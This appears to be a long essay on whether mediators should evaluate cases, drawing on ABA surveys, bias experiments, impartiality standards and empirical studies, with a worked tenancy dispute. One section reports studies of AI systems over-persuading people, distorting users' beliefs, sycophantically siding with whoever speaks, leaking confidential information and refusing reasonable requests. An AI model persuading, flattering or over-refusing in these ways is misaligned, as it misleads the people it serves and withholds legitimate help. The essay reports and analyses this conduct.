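Lawyers who hire mediators in large civil cases mostly want analysis from them. The main evidence comes from the American Bar Association Section of Dispute Resolution's *Task Force on Improving the Quality of Mediation*, which was set up in 2006 and reported in 2008. The task force held 30 group discussions with more than 200 people in nine cities in the United States and Canada, collected 109 questionnaires and interviewed 13 parties by telephone. It deliberately picked experienced people. Of the questionnaire respondents, 94% were lawyers and 82% had attended more than 30 mediations.

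Among the users, 95% thought that having the mediator analyse strengths and weaknesses would help in at least half of their cases, and 95% thought the same of pointed questions. Only 60% thought so of predicting the court result. Perhaps experienced lawyers trust their own forecasts and want help with the other side, or with their own client.

The mediators were much more reluctant than the users. Among users, 84% thought recommending a specific settlement would help in at least half of cases, compared with only 38% of mediators. About 75% of users and 30% of mediators thought the same of applying some pressure to accept a specific solution. The task force had no data that explained the gap, but guessed that mediators may be more aware of the danger to self-determination and neutrality, or may use these techniques more often, or more subtly, than they realise.

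Although the users were enthusiastic, nearly half said there were times when a mediator should not assess strengths and weaknesses, and nearly half said the same about recommending a settlement. The findings on pressure are hard to interpret, because about as many users valued a mediator who refrained from pressure as valued one who exerted it. The ABA Section of Dispute Resolution suggests that some of those who valued pressure may have meant pressure to keep talking.

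*Mediation Quality Task Force (Mediator Analytical Techniques)* (2008), a blog post on the findings, concludes that users want evaluation to depend on the situation. It recommends that the mediator and the lawyers agree beforehand on when she will evaluate, for example only in caucus and after an impasse.

The parties were warier than their lawyers. Six of the twelve who answered objected to a mediator saying "I think this is the best offer you're going to get". Eight of eleven objected to a mediator telling them what to do, as in "You should accept this offer". The samples are tiny, but people who have to live with a settlement may well feel differently about such remarks than lawyers who negotiate for a living.

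None of this applies easily to Ana and Ben. The task force limited its conclusions to private civil cases in which the parties have lawyers, excluding family and community disputes. It warned that the effects could be very different for people who have no lawyer to help them "evaluate, understand and filter" what a mediator tells them. It also asked what people found helpful, not whether they still made their own decisions.

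### When both sides expect to win

One reason to want an outside opinion is that people judge their own cases badly. *Self-serving bias* is the tendency to see the result that benefits oneself as the fair or likely one. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Pairs of people took the two roles, read the same file and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more, on average, than those playing the driver.

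When people learned their role before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. So the bias seems to arise largely while people read the evidence, and Ana and Ben have known their roles from the beginning.

A simplified version of their dispute shows why this blocks a settlement. Suppose a court would order Ana to return either the whole €900 or nothing, and a trial would cost each of them €100, whoever wins. Ben puts his chance of winning at 80%. He expects to get 0.8 × 900 − 100 = €620 from a trial, so he won't settle for less. Ana puts her chance of losing at 30%. She expects a trial to cost her 0.3 × 900 + 100 = €370, so she won't pay more than that to settle. The least Ben will accept is €250 more than the most Ana will pay, even though settling would save them €200 in combined trial costs.

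| Ben's estimate of his chance | Ana's estimate of Ben's chance | Ben needs at least | Ana pays at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | €620 | €370 | Gap of €250 |
| 55% | 55% | €395 | €595 | Any sum from €395 to €595 suits both |
| 67.5% | 42.5% | €507.50 | €482.50 | Gap of €25 |
| 50% | 30% | €350 | €370 | Any sum from €350 to €370 suits both |
| 80% | 60% | €620 | €640 | Any sum from €620 to €640 suits both |

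If the mediator says 55% and both believe her, they have a €200 range to bargain in. If each moves only halfway towards her figure, they are still €25 apart. They can settle when their estimates differ by about 22 percentage points or less, because €900 times that difference is then no more than their combined costs of €200.

The condition doesn't require the estimates to be accurate. Ana and Ben could settle just as easily if both accepted an estimate of 10%, or of 95%. Suppose Ben was right that his chance was 80%. If he settles at €495, he gets €125 less than his expected net result in court. If Ana was right, she overpays by the same amount. Either of them might gladly accept that loss to avoid the delay and risk of a trial, but they can't choose to accept it if the mediator has convinced them that there is no loss. A high settlement rate is therefore little evidence that the estimates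 were good.

In the last two rows of the table, the mediator persuades only one of them. They settle at about €360 if she talks Ben down to 50%, and at about €630 if she talks Ana up to 60%. Either way, she has done much to decide the outcome, even though she never named a sum and both parties agreed freely to the terms. In the Wolters Kluwer blog post discussed earlier, Lande links much of the concern about explicit evaluation to bargaining by offer and counteroffer, where a change in one side's confidence directly affects its next offer.

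The experiments also suggest a way to narrow the gap without a forecast. Babcock and Loewenstein report that warning people about self-serving bias did not help, because they assumed that it affected their opponent and not themselves. But when the experimenters also asked people to list the weaknesses of their own case, the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. This exercise is close to reality testing. The participants had much less at stake than real litigants, and someone like Ben can't list a weakness in his legal position that he has never heard of. Still, a mediator who wants to correct overconfidence has good reason to try this before she offers a forecast such as "55%".

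### Whether an AI's estimate is harder to refuse

An AI mediator could give Ben the same 55% in a few seconds, along with several paragraphs of reasons. Love's point about weight applies here, since recent experiments suggest people find such advice very persuasive.

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders and colleagues (2025) showed lay people legal advice written by either a lawyer or a language model. Those who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice. Fluency may be part of the reason. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The overestimate shrank when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence. This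 is encouraging because developers can control a model's wording much more easily than a party's trust in it.

Giving reasons doesn't necessarily protect Ben either. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), a model and paid human persuaders tried to influence people taking a quiz for money. The quiz-takers followed the model more often than they followed the humans, whether they were being steered towards the right answer or the wrong one. If an AI mediator's estimate is mistaken, its explanation may make the mistake more convincing. Models have improved since these experiments and may well persuade better now.

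People may also hand over a decision without noticing, or may like doing so. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common when people discussed relationships. In one pattern, Claude gave a definitive moral judgment about someone who wasn't there, which is what Ben would get if he asked a chatbot to pronounce on Ana. Users rated conversations with more potential for distortion more favourably than others. So a developer can't show that an AI leaves decisions to the parties just by asking whether they were satisfied.

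In all of these studies, people heard from the AI without an opponent present. In a shared conversation, Ana and Ben would each have reason to attack an estimate that favours the other, which might make both of them less deferential to the AI. In separate caucuses, neither can challenge what the AI tells the other, so it could persuade Ben to lower his estimate to 50% without Ana having to reconsider her 30%.

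## Impartiality: can a mediator say one party is right and still serve both?

If a mediator persuades Ben in his caucus that he has only a 50% chance, but doesn't challenge Ana's hopes, Ben may feel that she took Ana's side. Kovach and Love object to evaluation in general because they think a mediator who assesses the case gives up her neutrality. Whether they are right depends on what neutrality means, and mediators find that hard to say. *Practice and Paradox* (Cobb and Rifkin, 1991) drew on interviews with 15 mediators. The legal scholar Carol Izumi notes in *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality* (2010) that 14 of them defined neutrality with the word "impartiality", which explains little.

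This question mixes up at least four meanings of impartiality. *No stake* means the mediator gains nothing if one party does better than the other. *Equal treatment* means she applies the same rules to both and gives both a proper hearing. *No opinion* means she has no view about who has the better case. *Equal effect* means her actions serve both equally well. A mediator can easily meet some of these standards and fail others.

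| What the mediator does | No stake | Equal treatment | No opinion | Equal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an even-handed session while hoping to rent Ana's spare room | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Points out to both that the flat-share agreement doesn't let Ana charge for ordinary wear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it helps only Ben |
| Gives each of them ten minutes to speak, though Ben gets flustered and Ana doesn't | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the format suits Ana |
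| Gives Ben extra help so that he can explain himself as well as Ana does | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hears both, then says a court would probably award Ben €800 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

No mediator could always meet the demand to affect both parties equally. Almost anything true and relevant about the flat-share agreement will help one of them, and if the mediator doesn't mention ordinary wear, that helps Ana.

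### What the American standard requires

The *Model Standards* of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution define impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice" and require a mediator both to be impartial and to avoid conduct that "gives the appearance of partiality". This wording dates from 2005, and the three organisations do not appear to have revised it since. In May 2025 the Pennsylvania Bar Association urged mediators to follow the *Model Standards*, and conference materials from spring 2026 still reproduce the 2005 text. Family mediators have separate standards, and a task force approved a new version of these in 2025, according to AFCC's *2025 Revision of the Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation*.

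The definition concerns the mediator's attitude to the parties. The *Model Standards* cover a mediator's stake in the outcome separately, under conflicts of interest, and advise against any fee that depends on the result. They do not require equal effect on the parties or forbid a mediator to have an opinion. The 1994 version was stricter and told mediators to "refrain from providing professional advice". Stark's *The Ethics of Mediation Evaluation* (1997) describes that wording as a compromise after much dissent. The 2005 version lets mediators provide information they are qualified to give, as long as they follow the other standards. Kovach and Love relied on the 1994 text, so someone making their argument today would have to rely mainly on the rule against appearing biased, since the party who hears bad news may well think the mediator is biased.

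### How an opinion costs trust

Kovach and Love write that a mediator's assessment "invariably favors one side over the other". "Favors" can mean the assessment helps Ben or the mediator prefers him, and only the second is favouritism. "Invariably" is also too strong. If Ben puts his chance of winning at 80% and Ana puts it at 30%, an estimate of 55% disappoints them both.

Their practical argument is better. The party who comes off worse may stop trusting the mediator or leave, as the shipping company's lawyer did. The prospect of an opinion already encourages parties to argue, and it can also make them less candid. Izumi explains that parties speak candidly because the mediator promises not to take sides or use what they tell her to help their opponent. Suppose Ben did scrape the table. If he expects the mediator only to help the two of them talk, he can admit it in caucus and ask how to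 put it right. But if he expects her to announce who has the better case, the admission counts against him, so he keeps it to himself and argues that the table was old. Ana hides her own weak points too. The mediator then has to form her opinion from two one-sided accounts, which will probably make it worse.

Mediators sometimes try to protect their neutrality by criticising each side's case in private. The Massachusetts Bar Association's *Just how important is neutrality in mediation* asks how far this can go before it compromises the mediator, and notes that private meetings strain neutrality even without such criticism. Some mediators now call themselves "multi-impartial" instead of neutral.

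### Judges and false balance

A judge who orders Ana to return €800 has decided for Ben, but nobody would call her partial for that alone. We expect her to have no stake in the outcome, to hear both sides before she decides, and to apply the same rules to each. Izumi quotes the legal theorist William Lucy, who writes that impartial rules of procedure must favour neither side, or favour or hinder both equally. A judge can meet all these requirements and still reach a firm opinion about who is right.

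So a mediator can have an opinion without being biased, but she lacks several protections that make a judge's opinion easier to accept. A judge doesn't meet privately with each side to discuss the merits. Wolters Kluwer's *Evaluative Mediation* says that arbitrators can't give one party a private opinion either, because they have to keep an open mind until they issue their decision. A judge normally gives reasons, and the loser can often appeal, whereas nobody reviews what a mediator told Ben in caucus. A judge also doesn't need the loser's trust, because the loser has to obey, but the mediator needs Ben to keep talking to her after she has told him he is wrong. The post concludes that a mediator shouldn't evaluate unless everyone knew from the outset that she might.

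A mediator who won't say that anyone is wrong can also mislead people through *false balance*, which means presenting two positions as about equally well supported when they aren't. In the simplified dispute from before, a court awards Ben €900 or nothing, and a trial costs each side €100. If Ben's real chance is 80% and both of them know it, any settlement from €620 to €820 suits both, and the middle is €720. If the mediator tells them that they both have a fair point and it could go either way, they will bargain between €350 and €550, and the middle is €450, which is €270 less for Ben.

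That remark was itself an evaluation, and it was wrong. A mediator who says at the start that she won't discuss the merits, and keeps to that, may leave Ben uninformed, but she hasn't told him that a strong case is weak.

Stark describes a version of false balance that is harder to spot. In his invented case, a landlord has kept $450 of a tenant's $900 deposit to pay for bathroom tiles. The local law gave him thirty days to return the money, and he took thirty-four. Neither of them knows that the tenant can therefore claim double the deposit, minus any damage. Even if he proved all $450 of damage, she could claim $1,350, before accounting for the $450 he has already returned. The mediators do know, and they help only the tenant if they tell her and only the landlord if they don't. She might not get double damages in court either, because the magistrates in Stark's example seldom award them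 to someone who hasn't asked for them.

Stark thinks mediators in this position tend to give "stunted" advice. They tell each party about the weaknesses of their case and leave out some of the strengths, partly because they want a settlement and partly because they don't want to look biased. Each party gets the same kind of criticism, so the treatment looks equal, but the tenant settles without knowing about her best argument. He proposes requiring mediators who choose to evaluate to give the parties enough information to make reasonably informed decisions about their rights, though he admits that even this is difficult. It would mean telling the tenant something that could cost the landlord hundreds of dollars. I think honest evaluation requires this, and a mediator who isn't willing to do it should not evaluate.

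Other critics go further. Izumi recounts a 1981 exchange in which Lawrence Susskind argued that environmental mediators should take responsibility for the fairness of agreements, even if they risk appearing less neutral. Joseph Stulberg replied that a commitment to neutrality is what makes a mediator act responsibly. *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality* is closer to Susskind's view, and suggests that mediators should debate partiality as an ethical standard.

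### Bias without a stated opinion

The charge of false balance assumes that the mediator can tell when one side is plainly wrong. Izumi watched two mediators in Michigan who seem to have been too sure that they could. A carpet cleaner was suing a couple of Asian descent for the unpaid $500 of a $1,000 bill. The couple wanted their $500 deposit back because the carpet hadn't dried as he had promised. He blamed them for shutting the basement door, and they said they had closed it only while preparing food. The mediators, who were both white, remarked to each other in private that the couple had failed to keep the door open. They never explored the question in their separate meetings with the parties and ended the mediation in under an hour.

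Izumi was the only observer who wasn't white, and she wondered whether race had affected whom the mediators believed. Colleagues she consulted suggested poor skills, time pressure or an ordinary judgment about credibility. One case isn't enough to show which explanation is right. Whatever the reason, the mediators had taken a side on a disputed fact without telling the couple, who had no chance to answer.

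Izumi's wider argument is about *implicit bias*, attitudes and stereotypes about social groups that affect people's judgment without their noticing. She acknowledges critics who doubt that the usual test for it, the Implicit Association Test, predicts how people behave. Seven years later, in *Implicit Bias and Prejudice in Mediation* (2017), Izumi still called mediating without bias extraordinarily difficult, if not impossible, and urged mediators to work at reducing their bias. If she is even partly right, mediators can't honestly guarantee that they have no opinion, because they may have one they don't know about.

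Cobb and Rifkin, who also taped more than 30 sessions at community mediation programmes in Massachusetts, found bias in the ordinary structure of a session. As *Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) summarises their finding, whoever speaks first casts themselves as the good party and the other as the bad one, and the mediator then unwittingly builds the discussion around that story. If Ben opens with "She kept my money", Ana spends her turn explaining why she isn't a thief. On this view, to be neutral the mediator has to actively help Ana tell a story of her own.

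Garcia and colleagues studied a case in which a party accused the mediator of bias. Sheila said that Doreen had failed to return a CD player and $250. The mediator invited Sheila to speak by asking "What's been going on?", but she offered Doreen a chance to "respond to some of the things that you've said". She also remarked on how stressful this must be for Sheila, but not for Doreen. Doreen objected, and after an argument the mediator ended the session. The mediator had given no opinion about who owed what. The researchers suspect that she was trying to help Sheila, who seemed distracted and less able to take part. She may have treated the two unequally so that they could take part more equally, but Doreen could see only the unequal treatment. The researchers suggest that a mediator who means to give one party extra help should say so openly, and let the other party object or ask for help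 too.

Parties who speak second don't always feel unfairly treated. *Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session* (Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard, 2019), a survey covering 35 sessions at community centres, found that parties who felt the mediator had treated both sides equally also rated her as more neutral. But neither speaking order nor talking time was significantly related to whether parties felt equally treated. The sample was small, and a party may not notice that the other side's story has shaped the discussion. Still, the result suggests that counting minutes is a poor way to check whether a mediator is impartial.

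### One principal or two

An AI mediator earns no fee, but the company that runs it might. If a letting agency paid for the AI that mediates between tenants and landlords, people could reasonably ask whether the agency cared who won. Even after settling that, we would still have to ask what it would mean for software to serve two people who want different things.

Most AI agents that deal with others on someone's behalf serve only that person. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests agents that act for a *principal* while talking to a *counterparty* whose interests may conflict with the principal's. In one example, the agent is selling a car for $15,000. The owner would accept $12,000 but doesn't want the buyer to know. The agent fails if it reveals the minimum, gives in to pressure or hints that the owner is in a hurry. It also fails if it is so guarded that it refuses the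 owner's reasonable requests. Of 13 models, nine failed at most a fifth of the tests, while three failed more than half, mostly by refusing too much. The counterparties were also language models, and Li and Shi expect human ones to be harder to handle.

To make agents more loyal, they wrote instructions telling the agent to treat the other side as an adversarial stranger whose words never override the principal's briefing. A mediator can't follow that rule for both Ana and Ben. In the earlier example where both accept a 55% chance, a loyal agent for Ben would push towards €595, the top of their bargaining range, while a loyal agent for Ana would push towards €395, the bottom. A mediator can't do both, and pushing in either direction would favour one of them.

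A mediator can owe both parties the duties that don't conflict. It can keep Ana's secrets and Ben's, lie to neither, explain the same rules to each, and look for terms that both would prefer to a trial. Telling Ben that he will probably lose can also help him decide, and his own lawyer might tell him the same. But the lawyer wouldn't tell Ana. If the mediator says it in front of both, Ana can use it to bargain against him.

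Li and Shi trace many failures to a habit of helping whoever is speaking, which they link to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. In a car sale, this habit makes the agent give in to the buyer. In separate caucuses, it could make a mediator agree with Ben and then with Ana. The mediator would be treating them equally, but neither could trust what it said.

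The agent also has to keep track of whom it is talking to. On a 12-item test, agents with the loyalty instructions often mistook the principal for the adversary, and wrongly refused the principal's requests in nine cases. When Li and Shi labeled each message with who would read the answer, the wrongful refusals fell to three. A mediator would also have to remember who told it each fact and whether that person had agreed to share it.

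### A secret that bears on who is right

Suppose Ana, in a private caucus, tells the AI that a friend rented Ben's room for June and paid her €450. Ben thinks the room was empty, and Ana's claim for June's rent depends largely on that. What may the AI do with this information?

An AI mediator that follows the *Model Standards* must not disclose Ana's secret, even indirectly, unless she agrees to share it. But it may not "knowingly misrepresent any material fact", so it can't tell Ben that the room was empty or that Ana's claim for June looks strong. The American Bar Association's ethics Opinion 518, issued in October 2025, covers misleading statements by lawyers who act as mediators. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* explains that lawyers may "puff", or exaggerate, for a client, but mediators may not, because parties rely on a neutral person to be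 honest with them. The American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications* adds that this matters particularly for people without lawyers. The opinion concerns human lawyers, but Ben has the same reason to rely on an AI he believes is neutral.

The AI should first talk to Ana. It can ask what she would say if a judge asked who lived in the room in June. It can also explain that a court might subtract the €450 from what Ben owes, and ask whether it may tell him. If she agrees, that solves the problem.

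If she refuses and Ben then asks for a prediction, every answer causes trouble. Suppose the AI would have put his chance at 55% before the caucus and now puts it at 80%. If it says 80%, Ben can tell that it learned something from Ana. If it says 55%, it misstates its estimate and understates his expected award by €225.

Refusing to answer can also give the secret away. Li and Shi warn that even "I can neither confirm nor deny" reveals that there is something to hide. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 20% chance that Ana is hiding something about June. If the AI always refuses when she is, and refuses one time in ten when she isn't, a refusal should raise his estimate to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%. If the AI refuses every such request, whatever it has heard, his estimate should stay at 20%.

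So the AI's answer, and its decision whether to answer, must not depend on the secret. It could have a fixed rule against making predictions once the caucuses have begun. Or it could announce at the start that its predictions will use only material both parties have seen. A human mediator would struggle to keep that promise, since she can't forget what Ana told her. An AI service could keep it by giving a fresh copy of the model only the shared material and nothing from either caucus.

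Telling the AI to be more careful is less promising. None of the methods that Li and Shi tried got rid of both leaks and excessive refusals, and reducing one tended to increase the other. For example, a very cautious mediator might protect Ana's secret by refusing to discuss the rent with anyone.

The fresh copy solves the problem of leaks but doesn't fully solve the problem of honesty. Its 55% is a fair reading of the shared material, and Ben can see from the label what it leaves out. But another part of the same service has information showing that the figure is too low, and Ben may be about to settle because of it. I would accept this for the ordinary things people hold back, such as the lowest offer they would take, but it is much harder to accept if Ana has told Ben that the room was empty. The *Model Standards* tell a mediator to take appropriate steps, which can include withdrawing,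 when a participant's conduct jeopardises a proper mediation. If Ana won't correct the lie, the AI should end the mediation without giving the reason. Ben may guess that something is wrong, but at least the AI won't have helped him sign an agreement that depends on a known lie. If Ana has merely said nothing about June, the answer is less clear, because people routinely hold things back when they bargain, and Ben could have asked her who was living in the room.

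## What studies of human mediators found about settlement and fairness

Evaluation by a mediator often goes with more settlements, and sometimes with unhappier parties, but neither effect is consistent, and the kind of evaluation seems to matter. Researchers have studied its effects on settlement and trust since the 1970s, in courthouses, community centres and pay negotiations. If overconfidence keeps people like Ana and Ben from settling, they should settle more often when a mediator tells them how a court would see their case. They should also trust that mediator less if Kovach and Love are right.

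### Forty-seven studies of what mediators do

In 2013 the American Bar Association's dispute-resolution section set up a task force to find out which mediator actions help and which do harm. Its members collected 91 articles and reports and kept the 47 with enough data on how mediators' actions related to outcomes. *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) sorts the actions into seven groups: pressing or directing the parties; recommending, suggesting or evaluating; eliciting the parties' own solutions; addressing emotions and relationships; building trust and organising the agenda; meeting each party privately before the mediation; and holding private meetings (caucuses) during it. The outcomes fall into three groups: settlement and related results, such as later court filings; the parties' views of the mediation and of each other; and their lawyers' views.

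None of the seven groups of actions had the same effect everywhere. *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force* (Wissler, 2018) counts the results for each group. The table below gives some of those counts and splits evaluation into three kinds. A study with mixed results appears in more than one count.

| What the mediator did | Settlement: worse / no effect / better | Parties' views: worse / no effect / better |
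|---|---|---|
| Recommended one settlement | 0 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 3 / 1 |
| Suggested possible options | 1 / 5 / 7 | 3 / 6 / 4 |
| Evaluated the case or gave opinions | 1 / 12 / 8 | 3 / 3 / 2 |
| Elicited the parties' own solutions | 0 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 2 |
| Pressed or directed the parties | 5 / 14 / 11 | 6 / 6 / 1 |
| Caucused during the mediation | 1 / 7 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 2 |

Across the three kinds of evaluation, 19 results linked evaluation to more settlement and only two to less. Eight results linked it to worse views among the parties and seven to better ones. Many studies also linked pressure to more settlement, but they rarely linked it to better opinions of the mediation.

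Eliciting solutions, which means asking Ana and Ben what they would suggest, had no bad results. Wissler therefore lists it among the actions with more potential for good than harm, and calls the potential of evaluation mixed. But only five studies examined eliciting and settlement, and only three examined eliciting and the parties' views. If eliciting harmed the parties' views as often as evaluation did, in 8 of 27 results, five independent results would still all show no harm about 17% of the time, so the lack of bad results could be due to chance.

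The task force gave every study equal weight, however large or careful it was. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so the twelve "no effect" results for evaluating the case don't show that evaluation has no effect. Researchers also used the same label for different behaviour, and some counted "evaluative" remarks as part of a "pressing" style. In all 47 studies, the parties met in person.

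Very few studies have looked at mediators who say which party is at fault. The closest behaviour in the studies the task force collected is criticising a party, which made no difference to settlement in civil, community or divorce cases. In community mediation, parties were less satisfied with a session in which the mediator criticised them. In civil cases, parties were also less satisfied when the mediator criticised the other side. Perhaps mediators criticise people mostly when the talks are already going badly, or perhaps a party who hears the other side criticised wonders what the mediator is telling the other side about them.

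### What happened in civil cases

The largest body of evidence on separate kinds of evaluation comes from Wissler's *Court-Connected Mediation in General Civil Cases* (2002), which used questionnaires from about 1,700 mediations in nine Ohio courts between 1992 and 2000. Mediation was free for the parties, and the courts did not penalise anyone for failing to settle. Parties, lawyers and mediators completed the questionnaires, and the parties and lawyers typically did so before leaving the courthouse. Wissler calculated each statistical relationship separately for each court and then averaged the results.

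Cases settled more often when the mediator either recommended a particular settlement or evaluated the merits. The parties found the process less fair and felt more pressure when the mediator recommended terms, but they found it fairer and felt no extra pressure when she evaluated the merits. If the mediators' actions caused these differences, Ben may welcome being told how strong his claim for the €900 looks and still resent being told to take €500.

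In one exception to this pattern, parties felt more pressure when the mediator expressed her views of the case, although they didn't find the process less fair. It is hard to see how a mediator could evaluate the merits without expressing a view, so people may have understood the two questions differently. Parties also felt more pressure when the mediator suggested several options, and settlement was no more likely.

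Unlike the parties, lawyers in the same courts found the process no less fair when the mediator recommended a settlement, and fairer when she helped the parties evaluate the case for themselves. In the earlier survey of what mediation users want, parties were also warier of recommendations than their lawyers were.

Wissler's two earlier studies looked at divorce mediation in Maine and Ohio. In Maine, people whose mediators recommended a settlement gave lower ratings of fairness only if they failed to settle. In Ohio, people who didn't settle were more likely to feel they had a chance to help decide the outcome if their mediators had evaluated the merits. This counts against the fear that an evaluation takes the decision away from the parties, though it reflects only the parties' own perceptions.

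James Wall and his colleagues watched 62 mediations rather than rely on questionnaires, which depend on people noticing and remembering what the mediator did. *Civil Case Mediations* (The Jury Expert, 2009) describes their study. At the time, the United States had roughly 250,000 civil mediations a year and almost no research on what happened in them. Pointing out strengths and weaknesses or stressing the risks of trial made no overall difference to settlement. But mediators who did this with the plaintiff a moderate number of times settled more cases than those who did it very rarely or constantly.

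*The effects of neutral, evaluative, and pressing mediator strategies* (Wall, Dunne and Chan-Serafin, 2011) compared three approaches. Neutral mediators didn't assess the case or try to move anyone, evaluative mediators gave a balanced analysis of both sides and their own opinion, and pressing mediators pushed the parties hard to change their positions. Evaluative mediators got agreement in 69% of cases and pressing mediators in 57%, while neutral mediators did worse than either. Mediators also did better when they kept to one strategy, and evaluative and pressing mediators did best when they had announced their style at the start.

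Parties were modestly less satisfied with evaluative and pressing mediators than with neutral ones. The researchers grouped the two assertive styles together, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from evaluation alone. Satisfaction was also lower when mediators made certain remarks, such as predicting the trial outcome or commenting on the weaknesses of either side's case.

Wall and Chan-Serafin (2014), in *Friendly Persuasion in Civil Case Mediations*, studied transcripts of fifty cases in which an assertive mediator had got an agreement, and asked why the parties weren't angrier. Part of their answer is that these mediators first established their legitimacy and then switched between assertive and neutral behaviour from round to round. This is plausible, but the study looked only at cases that settled, so it can't rule out that other mediators did the same and failed to get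 an agreement.

The same kind of evaluation can also go with opposite results in different courts. Deborah Hensler (2001) looked at civil mediation in four courts. When mediators gave the parties an estimate of what the case was worth, settlement was more likely in one court, less likely in another and no different in the other two. Lawyers who heard an estimate were less satisfied with the mediation on their clients' behalf in one court, but not in the other three. Expectations might explain some of this, since in early neutral evaluation, where everyone comes for an assessment, lawyers were more satisfied when they got one.

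### Does hostility change the effect?

Lim and Carnevale (1990) studied a mixture of disputes, nearly half of them between employers and unions. Mediators who suggested compromises, trade-offs or a particular settlement got no better results overall, but their suggestions were associated with better results when the parties were very hostile and worse results when they weren't. A plausible explanation is that if Ana were hostile to Ben, she might reject €500 because he proposed it, yet accept the same figure from a mediator. If the two were still on good terms, a mediator's figure might only interrupt a conversation that was going well.

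In 1989, Hiltrop found almost the reverse in labour disputes. Mediators' suggestions were associated with more settlement when hostility was low, the parties wanted to settle and their positions were close, and with less settlement when hostility was high. A natural explanation is that a suggestion can help finish a deal that is nearly done but can't do much for people who still want to fight.

In *Mediator Tactics and Sources of Conflict*, Posthuma, Dworkin and Swift found that in collective bargaining, pressure helped when one side's inflexibility was the obstacle, whereas discussing alternatives made settlement less likely. When hostility was high, mediators did better by concentrating on the negotiation process. Together, these studies make it very likely that the effect of a suggestion depends on the dispute, and they don't support a rule such as "recommend terms when the parties are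 hostile".

### The Maryland courtroom study

The study closest to Ana and Ben's situation is the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), which covers 116 cases and 269 participants at courthouses in Baltimore City and three Maryland counties. Many of the cases were small claims or landlord-tenant disputes, and few participants had a lawyer with them. They had come for a trial and agreed to try mediation, or a similar settlement conference, while they waited. The average session lasted less than an hour, and 49% of the cases ended in an agreement.

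Lorig Charkoudian led the research and wrote the later journal version, *What works in alternative dispute resolution?*, with two colleagues. Her team surveyed people before and after each session, while two observers in the room classified what the mediator and the parties did. The observers had trained until they agreed at least 80% of the time on how often each behaviour occurred. The team telephoned participants again an average of about four months later and checked court records after a year.

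Charkoudian then used a statistical method called factor analysis to find which mediator behaviours tended to occur together. Three groups emerged:

- *Eliciting solutions* meant asking the parties for ideas, summarising those ideas and asking how they would work.
- *Reflecting* meant restating people's feelings and the interests behind their demands.
- *Offering opinions and solutions* meant that the mediator gave her own, and in some of the analyses it also included legal assessments.

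The "opinion" code covered views about the dispute or a possible solution, but also stories from the mediator's own life, praise for both parties and finishing someone's sentence. So the score reflects how much the mediator spoke from her own point of view, and only partly how much she judged the case.

Eliciting solutions had the best results. When mediators did more of it, people were more likely to report that they had understood each other, that the other person had taken responsibility and that the mediator had not pressured them. It was also the only group of mediator behaviours associated with more agreements. Each extra point on the eliciting score was associated with about 3.4 times the odds of agreement, which would raise an even chance of settling to about 77%, and with about 65% lower odds of returning to court for enforcement within a year.

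The finding on agreement is partly circular. Observers counted it as summarising solutions when the mediator summed up an agreement the parties had made, and even when she handed them the written document. A session that ended in agreement would therefore tend to score higher on eliciting, whatever had led to the agreement. The finding on returns to court is less affected, because the analysis controlled for whether the parties had agreed. Still, both analyses used 21 explanatory variables with fewer than 100 cases, so the exact sizes of these effects are not very reliable.

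Mediators' opinions and solutions had no significant effect on agreement or on anything people reported straight after the session. But months later, people whose mediators had offered more of them were less satisfied with the outcome, less likely to recommend the process and less likely to think they had changed how they approached conflict.

There are several reasons to be careful with this delayed effect:

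- The team reached only 114 of the 269 participants, and they were more likely to reach those who felt that the mediator had listened to them.
- About half the cases had not settled in the session, so for many people "the outcome" could mean a later deal or a judge's decision.
- Across the 18 outcomes that Charkoudian's main analyses tested, one would expect about one significant result by chance. Offering opinions produced two, both unfavourable, while eliciting produced six, all favourable.

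The evidence that eliciting helps is thus a good deal firmer than the evidence that opinions hurt.

Time spent in caucus had no significant effect on whether people reached agreement. But the longer people spent apart, the more powerless they felt, the more they felt that the mediator had pressured them and controlled the result, and the less satisfied they were with what they got. Each additional tenth of the session spent in caucus was associated with roughly 80% higher odds of a return to court for enforcement. These associations remained after the analysis controlled for signs of conflict such as earlier calls to the police, which matters because mediators often separate people who are fighting. The findings give some reason to doubt the advice to give bad news only in private.

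Participants were also more likely to report that the two sides had understood each other when at least one mediator was of their own race. They gained more confidence that they could speak up and make a difference, and that the court cared. The researchers compared the races that participants and mediators had given for themselves, and did not ask participants what they thought about race. They think the finding is due largely to the setting in Baltimore, where there were many African American participants and white mediators. A match might change how the mediator behaves, which was Izumi's worry in the carpet case, or how safe the participant feels, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

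### A different result for parents

A companion study of custody disputes used much the same method with 135 cases and 270 parents. Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation* reports that eliciting solutions was again associated with more agreement. But "telling", which included opinions, proposed solutions and legal assessments, had no significant positive or negative effects. The custody study did not find the delayed dissatisfaction seen in the small claims study.

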